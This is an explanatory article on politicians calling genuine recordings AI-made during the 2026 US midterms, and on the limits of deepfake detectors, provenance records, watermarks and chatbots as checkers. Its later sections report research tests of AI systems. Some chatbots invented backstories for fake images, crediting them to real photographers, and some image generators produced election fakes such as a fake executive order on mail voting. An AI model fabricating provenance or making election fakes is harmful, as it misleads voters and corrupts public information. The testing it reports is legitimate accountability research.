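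A court can compel testimony, a power voters lack. Pennypacker could make Musk say under oath whether he had spoken the words, but Goodwin could only ask Moss's spokesperson and report that she got no answer.

People can also reject genuine footage without prompting from a politician. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a university project on the integrity of digital records, told The American Prospect (2026) that people had dismissed real videos of Alex Pretti in a confrontation with immigration officers. Federal agents shot Pretti dead in Minneapolis in January 2026, so he could not confirm or deny that the videos were real. The usual definition of the liar's dividend fits this case badly, because people can sincerely believe that a real video is fake.

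Unlike a politician caught on tape, Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, wanted viewers to believe a genuine recording. During the war with Iran in 2026, he posted a video from a café to disprove rumours that he was dead. Days earlier, a trick of the light at a press conference had made him appear to have a sixth finger, a well-known flaw of older image generators, so in the café he held up both hands for viewers to count his fingers. Many users still called the video AI. Some asked why his cup stayed full after a large gulp, and others compared his ears with those in old photographs. According to Βλαχάκης, one detection tool rated the genuine video "96.9% AI."

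The table sorts the cases by who raised the doubt and how firmly.

| Recording | Who raised the doubt | Form of the doubt | Status of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's blunders in the Lincoln Project ad | The person shown | Flat denial | Genuine |
| Audio attributed to Moss | The alleged speaker | Flat denial | Unresolved |
| Fine at the mailbox | The person shown | Vague suggestion | Almost certainly genuine |
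| White House window | The president, about his own residence | Flat denial | Apparently genuine |
| Evidence of a strike on an Iranian school | The president, about his own government | Vague suggestion | Evidence of a US strike, according to Goodwin |
| Musk's 2016 remarks | His company's lawyers | Vague suggestion | Genuine |
| Pretti and immigration officers | Other people | Dismissal as fake | Genuine |
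| Netanyahu in the café | Social media users | Dismissal as fake | Genuine |

Only the recordings of Fine and Moss involve candidates in the 2026 midterms. Both men made their denials about two weeks after winning their primaries, so the denials cannot have affected those results.

### Denials that held up

Some politicians who call a recording fake are telling the truth. In March 2025 a supposedly leaked recording circulated in which Vice President JD Vance appears to criticise Elon Musk. Vance denied that it was authentic. PolitiFact (2025) reported that a computer scientist at Northwestern University judged it likely fabricated and possibly AI-generated, and that the people sharing it gave no details of where it came from. The Moss clip also lacks details of its origin, though experts found no sign of AI in it.

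James Talarico was out of public view from 30 September to 9 October 2026, in the last weeks of the Texas Senate race, and his office said he had the flu. On 11 October Nick Sortor, who posts political news on X, released a 47-second phone call in which a woman seems to confirm that a mental health facility in Ohio had just discharged him. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) collects the responses, which came quickly. The facility stated the same day that it had never treated Talarico, and he wrote that he had "never even been to Ohio." *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026) reports that New York Times footage showed him at home with the flu.

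Talarico's voice isn't on the recording, so comparing voices could not have settled anything. Even proof that the call was real would not have shown he was a patient, because a real employee might have been mistaken or looking at somebody else's record. The convincing evidence was about where Talarico had been. Saul and his co-hosts discussed several theories about who was behind the recording, from people chasing online engagement to a campaign setting a trap, but voters didn't need to know which was right.

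Talarico's denial was also much easier to check than Moss's or Fine's. He made a definite claim about his whereabouts, and an institution with its own records backed him up within hours. Moss didn't say which words were false, and Fine said he couldn't remember. A denial that reporters have checked and confirmed deserves more belief than a vague one, though vagueness isn't proof of lying, since an innocent person may have no alibi for a conversation that never took place.

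### JD Vance asks for "another chance"

A fake can also resemble something a politician really said. On 20 September 2026 a TikTok account posted an AI-generated video of Vance and labelled it as AI. The fake Vance admits that "things are bad," complains about expensive gas and a "stupid war in Iran," and asks viewers for a second chance. A few hours later someone had posted the video on X, boasting that it had two million likes on TikTok.

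The real Vance had made a similar request at a summit hosted by the All-In podcast, which published the recording on 15 September. When a host asked him what message voters should hear before the midterms, Vance listed tax cuts and changes to immigration policy, said there was a lot left to do, and asked voters to "give us another chance" or another couple of years. He did not say that things were bad or call the war stupid.

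Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) correctly states in its opening lines that the video is AI-made but that Vance did ask for "another chance" at a summit. But the headline calls the clip a "FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance,'" and someone who reads no further could easily conclude that he never asked for one.

The fact-check rated the video fake, but readers may remember it as saying the words were fake. Vance asks for "a second chance" at the start of the fake, and he said "another chance" at the summit. The phrases are so similar that a person who searches for the genuine words may find an article with "FAKE" in its title. If a Democrat later quotes the real remark, a Vance supporter who saw the headline can sincerely reply that the quote came from a deepfake, and can find a fact-check that seems to prove it.

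Vance can benefit from this without denying anything. He could also fairly object if opponents quoted his real words as if he had said them in the mood of the fake video, because his request came at the end of a list of achievements and wasn't an apology. An accurate headline would have to separate the real request from the fake video, for example "Vance asked voters for another chance, but this video of him is AI."

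The Republican ad in which an AI-generated Talarico reads his old posts carries the same risk for its makers. A voter who hears that the video was a deepfake may decide that Talarico never wrote the posts, which would discredit the sponsor's best evidence.

A politician's allies could do this on purpose, by releasing an exaggerated fake of a real, embarrassing remark and waiting for fact-checkers to debunk it. This would be a subtler version of the plan Chesney and Citron described, in which a liar makes a fake to contradict the evidence. Nothing suggests that anyone did so here. The Vance video mocked him, and its maker labelled it as AI.

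### Why successful denials are hard to count

Greg Bowen, a Democratic consultant in Michigan, told Goodwin that people could now easily dismiss controversies as fake, and Goodwin writes that politicians are "increasingly" doing so. The misinformation researcher Claire Wardle expected the Moss case to repeat itself "in every single congressional district." The known cases from 2026 are far fewer than the country's 435 districts, but they are a poor guide to how often the tactic works, because a false denial is confirmed only when somebody proves the recording genuine, and that rarely happens when the denial succeeds.

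Suppose a reporter obtains a secret recording of a candidate insulting voters, and the candidate's spokesman says it is AI-generated. The source won't come forward, experts can't authenticate the file, and the editor reasonably decides not to publish. If the recording was genuine, the denial worked, and the public never learns about the recording or the denial. The candidate may not even need to deny it if the source expects nobody to believe the recording and keeps it private.

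Other stories, like the one about Moss, are published but never settled. A count that leaves them all out would miss the lies that worked, but treating every one as a successful lie would accuse innocent people.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Twenty politicians falsely claim that genuine recordings are AI-made. Editors drop 8 of the stories, 7 are published but remain unresolved, and reporters prove the other 5 recordings genuine. The public record then contains 5 confirmed false denials, all of which failed, although 15 of the 20 politicians avoided exposure. If another 6 politicians truthfully say that recordings of them are fake, but nobody can trace the fakes, there are 13 unresolved stories, and an outsider can't tell which 7 involve lies.

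The small number of confirmed cases makes a wave of blatant denials about public events in 2026 unlikely. Opponents badly want to prove that a damaging recording is real, and reporters like a story about a politician caught lying about AI. If dozens of candidates had disowned footage of rallies or televised interviews, somebody would almost certainly have noticed, because such events have witnesses and other cameras. False denials about private phone calls and closed meetings can be harder to disprove, because the person who made the recording may be the only one able to vouch for it and may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

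Newsrooms could provide part of the missing count by logging each damaging recording they receive, whether its subject blamed AI, and why they did or did not publish it. Comparing those logs across several elections would show whether editors were dropping more stories after such denials, but not how many of the dropped recordings were genuine, since editors dropped them because they couldn't tell.

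## How a recording can be checked

An editor can run a disputed recording through a deepfake detector, which is software that scores how likely a file is to be AI-made. The editor can also check the file for a provenance record, which is signed data stating where the file came from and how it was edited, or compare the recording with other evidence, such as witnesses and other footage. Any of these methods can expose a fake under the right conditions. Proving that a genuine recording is genuine is usually harder, and an editor has to do this once a politician has dismissed the recording as AI-made.

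### From a score to a verdict

Developers usually build a detector by training a neural network on large collections of real and fake files. The network learns statistical differences between the collections, which may be too faint for a person to see or hear. The detector then gives each new file a score, often a percentage, and labels the file fake if the score is above a threshold. A file that scores 60 percent is labelled fake at a threshold of 50 percent but genuine at 90 percent. As with a viewer's cut-off, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through.

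People easily misread a detector's percentage score. A score of 90 percent means that the file closely resembles the fakes used to train the detector. The score equals the chance that the file is fake only if the developers calibrated the detector on similar files with a similar share of fakes, which they can hardly do for a secret tape of a Senate candidate.

Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores files at random.

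### Fakes from the wild

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on files that social media users, or users of Oren Etzioni's nonprofit TrueMedia.org, had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Etzioni co-wrote the paper.

The open-source detectors had AUCs close to 1 on the older test sets their developers had used. On the new files, the AUC fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a fall of that size leaves a detector little better than guessing. The best open-source detector, used as released, had an AUC of 0.58.

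The older test sets were probably too easy and too uniform. Many contain outdated face swaps, some so crude that the face is off-centre on the head, and a detector can score well on them by learning quirks that deepfakes in circulation don't share. Detectors did better after the team retrained them on part of the new collection, and commercial detectors also beat open-source ones that hadn't been retrained. No detector matched human forensic analysts. The team's trained labellers disagreed with one another on fewer than 10 percent of the items they double-checked, so the team thought a good detector should get at least 90 percent right.

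People mostly submitted files that they could not judge themselves, so detectors would probably do better on a random sample of what is online. But the harder files are a fairer test of how detectors would handle a disputed campaign recording. The audio results may overstate the commercial detectors' accuracy, because when the team could not find a source that settled whether a clip was fake, it labelled the clip fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

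The labellers decided what was real by running reverse image searches, looking for full-length originals, reading professional fact-checks and checking for visible flaws. The test therefore largely measured how well detectors matched the results of ordinary checking by people.

TrueMedia opened its tool to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public in September. It shut the tool down in January 2025 and released the code, so voters in 2026 could no longer upload a suspicious ad there. Anyone reviving the tool would have to keep retraining its detectors and pay the companies whose commercial models it used. Chandra and colleagues could not afford to run every commercial model on their whole collection because the companies charged per query. Their contracts with the companies required them to hide which company's model got which score, so an editor cannot use their paper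 to choose between products.

Newer results suggest that false alarms are also a serious problem. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The tools wrongly labelled 13.33 percent of authentic images as AI-generated, and the worst tool mislabelled 40 percent. The detector that misjudged Benjamin Netanyahu's café video made the same kind of error. A politician who wants to disown a genuine photograph or video could try several detectors and publish the result he likes.

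### Why a low score proves little

A detector may give an AI fake a low score because its generator is newer than any in the detector's training data, or because compression has erased the traces of AI generation. Even a perfect AI detector would not flag a fake made without AI, such as a misleading edit or a human impersonation.

Suppose a politician has called a clip fake, and a voter thinks there is a 33 percent chance he is right. She runs it through a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 13 percent of genuine files. If the detector labels the clip genuine, the chance it is fake drops to about 5 percent. If the detector catches only half of fakes, the chance drops only to about 22 percent. She would need to know how well the detector catches fakes made with the newest generators, and test results for those usually arrive late.

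### Signing a file at the camera

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When someone takes a photograph, a camera that supports the standard computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as its model and the time, and signs the record with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone can check the signature using a matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority shows which company the key belongs to.

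If the photographer then crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the program adds another record and signs it with its own key. This record lists the crop, refers to the camera's record and contains a hash of the cropped version. An AI tool can also record that it generated part of the picture. The file carries a history of its edits as long as every program that changed it added a record.

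To check the picture, a viewer opens it in an app or on a website that reads these records. The app recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. If the two differ, the file has changed since it was last signed. If they match and the certificate is valid, the viewer can see which device or program signed the file and the edits listed in the record.

The viewer still doesn't know whether the scene took place. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen that shows a deepfake, and the photograph will carry a valid signature. Cameras can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got its Z6III camera to sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

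### What an upload removes

Social media platforms usually shrink and recompress uploads, and many discard the attached data, so viewers lose the name of the signer, the time and the edit history. Even if the platform kept the original record, its hash would no longer match the compressed file. A platform can avoid the problem by checking the record on upload, showing viewers the result and signing a new record for its own version. A screenshot or screen recording also lacks the record, because it is a new file.

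Adoption has grown, mostly in professional cameras. Leica sold the first camera with built-in signing in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon later added it to some of their models. In 2025, Sony announced a camcorder that signs video. Google's Pixel 10 phone, from the same year, attaches a record to every photo taken with its own camera app. These products do little to help verify the secret recordings that politicians most want to deny, which are usually made on whatever phone was in the room and may contain only sound.

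Platforms mostly use the records to find AI content. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that Meta's election plan includes using C2PA data to label AI-made material. Indicator, a publication about online deception, wrote in May 2026 that platforms had fallen short of their promises to label such content. A 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to show provenance data from January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028, so neither duty applied during the midterms.

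A missing record is therefore very weak evidence that a file is fake. Suppose a third of disputed recordings are fake, no fake has a camera's signature, and 2 percent of the genuine recordings do. Learning that a recording is unsigned then raises the chance that it is fake from 33.3 to 33.8 percent.

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The American Prospect that campaigns should invest heavily in provenance for their authentic material. If a campaign signed everything it published and told voters where to check, an unsigned video presented as its official announcement would look suspicious. This would not help with a recording someone else made of the candidate, since the campaign would never have signed it.

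### Watermarks from AI companies

AI companies can also mark what their tools produce. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says the company marks images with both signed C2PA data and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. SynthID puts an invisible pattern in the content itself, so it can survive some changes that would remove attached data.

A company's watermark is strong evidence that its tool made or edited the file, but the absence of one does little to rule out AI. Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site, reported in July that Google's chatbot Gemini could recognise the company's watermark only in content from Google's own tools, although other companies had started to use it. A separate verification portal was open only to journalists and other media professionals, who had to join a waiting list. Anyone can also run an open model on their own computer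 and leave out the watermark.

Even a company's own checker can be unreliable. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored photo that made an arrested activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, appear to be crying. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini whether the picture contained the company's watermark and got contradictory answers. But Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had already posted a version in which Levy Armstrong was not crying, so comparing the two pictures showed the alteration.

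Since early August 2026, California has required AI companies with at least a million users to offer a free public tool for detecting their own output. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS found that seven of the 13 companies they checked appeared to have no such tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image made by its own company's AI. Compliance Week reports that Washington State plans similar requirements from January. More tools would help, but a voter who doesn't know which AI made a picture may have to try them one after another.

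### An axe, a TV station and a synthetic voice

On 28 October 2026, six days before the election, an account on X posted what looked like a report by WABI, a television station in Maine. According to the post, several staff members alleged that Troy Jackson, the Democratic nominee for US Senate, had threatened to "cut any insubordinate staffer in half" with his logging axe. Lead Stories published *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026) the next day.

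Lead Stories contacted WABI, and the station's general manager, Kim Petry, replied the same day that the video was fabricated and seemed to use a synthetic voice. Petry said WABI had not produced, aired or authorised it. The station had asked X to take it down.

Lead Stories also ran the video through a detector from Hive, one of the companies whose models Chandra and colleagues had tested. It gave scores of 99.1 percent for AI-generated speech but 12.3 percent for AI-generated video. With a threshold of 50 percent, the sound would count as fake and the pictures as real. The two scores are compatible because a forger can put a synthetic voice over ordinary footage and copied graphics. Anyone who checked only the pictures might have concluded that the report was genuine.

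The station's denial was stronger evidence than the detector's result. WABI knows what it broadcasts, whereas a high speech score shows at most that a computer made the voice, and a real news report could use a synthetic narrator. The detector's result was still useful because it did not depend on the denial. If Petry had been mistaken or lying, there would have been no particular reason to expect the voice to score 99.1 percent.

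Proof that WABI did not make the report does not settle whether any staff member ever made the allegation. Lead Stories searched Google News, Yahoo News and WABI's website and found no matching story. This is good evidence that none did, because other newsrooms would have been very unlikely to ignore a Senate candidate threatening people with an axe in the last week of a campaign. It would be much weaker evidence if the allegation were dull or had surfaced only an hour earlier.

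Lead Stories did the checks in less than an hour, not counting the time spent waiting for the station and writing the article. Its archived copies show that it saved the post at 16:28 UTC, the detector's page at 16:35 and the search of WABI's site at 17:20. Using a real station's name makes a fake more believable, but it also gives fact-checkers someone to contact. Lead Stories had debunked a similar fake that month, a supposed report from a Cleveland station about Sherrod Brown that used AI-generated audio.

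Without a named station, checking takes more work. Fact-checkers look for the earliest copy of a clip, a longer version, and footage of the same event from another angle. In its guide for voters, the Texas Tribune recommends InVID-WeVerify, a browser extension for tracing where a picture or video first appeared, and warns voters not to rely on AI detectors alone. For a private conversation, the best evidence is usually the original file on the device that recorded it, along with an account from someone who can say who was there. If the original is longer than the clip online, it can help show whether somebody took a sentence out of context.

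### Asking a chatbot

Voters who have never heard of Hive or C2PA may ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a test of how well this works, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran between February and August 2026. The researchers gave six chatbots false claims about elections, and all six refused to endorse them, even under pressure. The researchers then used AI tools to make fake evidence, including a person stuffing a drop box with ballots and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. When they showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most of the chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves.

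In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven co-authors, called the chatbots "terrible" at this task. Some had invented a backstory for a fake, linking it to a real event or crediting it to a real photographer. A voter could mistake such details for proof that somebody had checked.

After California's law took effect, the centre tested the chatbots again. Norden said only Gemini looked at the data attached to the image and improved as a result. It also became more cautious, reporting what the data showed and telling users to look for other sources. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still weren't looking for the labels the law requires. Norden also pointed out that the law doesn't require companies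 to use labels that other companies' tools can read.

Later in October the centre reran its tests of six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. The invisible watermark remained, according to EconoTimes, but voters need a tool to detect it.

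Norden said in August that the centre had contacted all the major AI companies the day it published the study, and that everyone had so far been "receptive" to talking.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, showed three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, videos from OpenAI's own generator, Sora, without their visible watermarks. The chatbots failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 78 to 95 percent of answers, depending on the chatbot. In a 2025 test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, none of seven chatbots could consistently say where ten real press photographs came from.

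A chatbot can fail to recognise a picture it made because it doesn't normally keep a list of everything it has made for other users. Unless it checks for a watermark or a record, it has to judge the picture by its appearance, as a person would. Alon Yamin, whose company Copyleaks sells AI detection, told AFP in a report carried by NDTV that such models lack the specialised visual training the task needs. Yamin has a commercial interest in this claim, but the test results support it.

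Chatbots get some of their correct answers from fact-checkers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them. Grok and one Gemini model needed the fact-check to say correctly that some AI images of Earth were not real, and two other Gemini models got it wrong even with the fact-check available. A chatbot is therefore least reliable in the first hours after a fake appears, when a voter is most likely to ask about it.

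### The last days of a campaign

The table compares the main methods on the two tasks.

| Method | Exposing a fake | Vindicating a genuine recording | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detector | A useful hint, weaker against new generators | Weak, because a low score has many possible explanations | Minutes |
| Provenance record or watermark | Strong if the file has an AI company's mark, otherwise little help | Strong if a camera signed the file and the record survived | Minutes, if the mark or record exists |
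| Ordinary corroboration | Strong if a supposed source or witness can refute it | Strong for public events, often weak for private conversations | Hours to weeks |

Exposing a fake is usually faster than confirming a genuine recording, because the people with the best evidence want to help. WABI had its reputation to protect, and the Ohio facility in the James Talarico hoax answered the same day. When a damaging recording is genuine, the politician has a strong reason not to help, and a reporter may have only an anonymous source and a compressed copy. The clip attributed to Jeremy Moss had still not been confirmed or debunked more than a month after his opponent reposted it.

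On the Sunday before an election, a newsroom can get a detector score within minutes and perhaps a denial from a television station by Monday, but it probably can't find a second witness to a private dinner by then. A detector score alone is a poor reason to publish the recording or to drop it.

A source can help an editor check a recording by keeping the original file and noting who else was in the room. Handing over the original is risky because its metadata may reveal which phone was used, and when and where the recording was made. The politician could use the same details that would convince an editor to identify the source.
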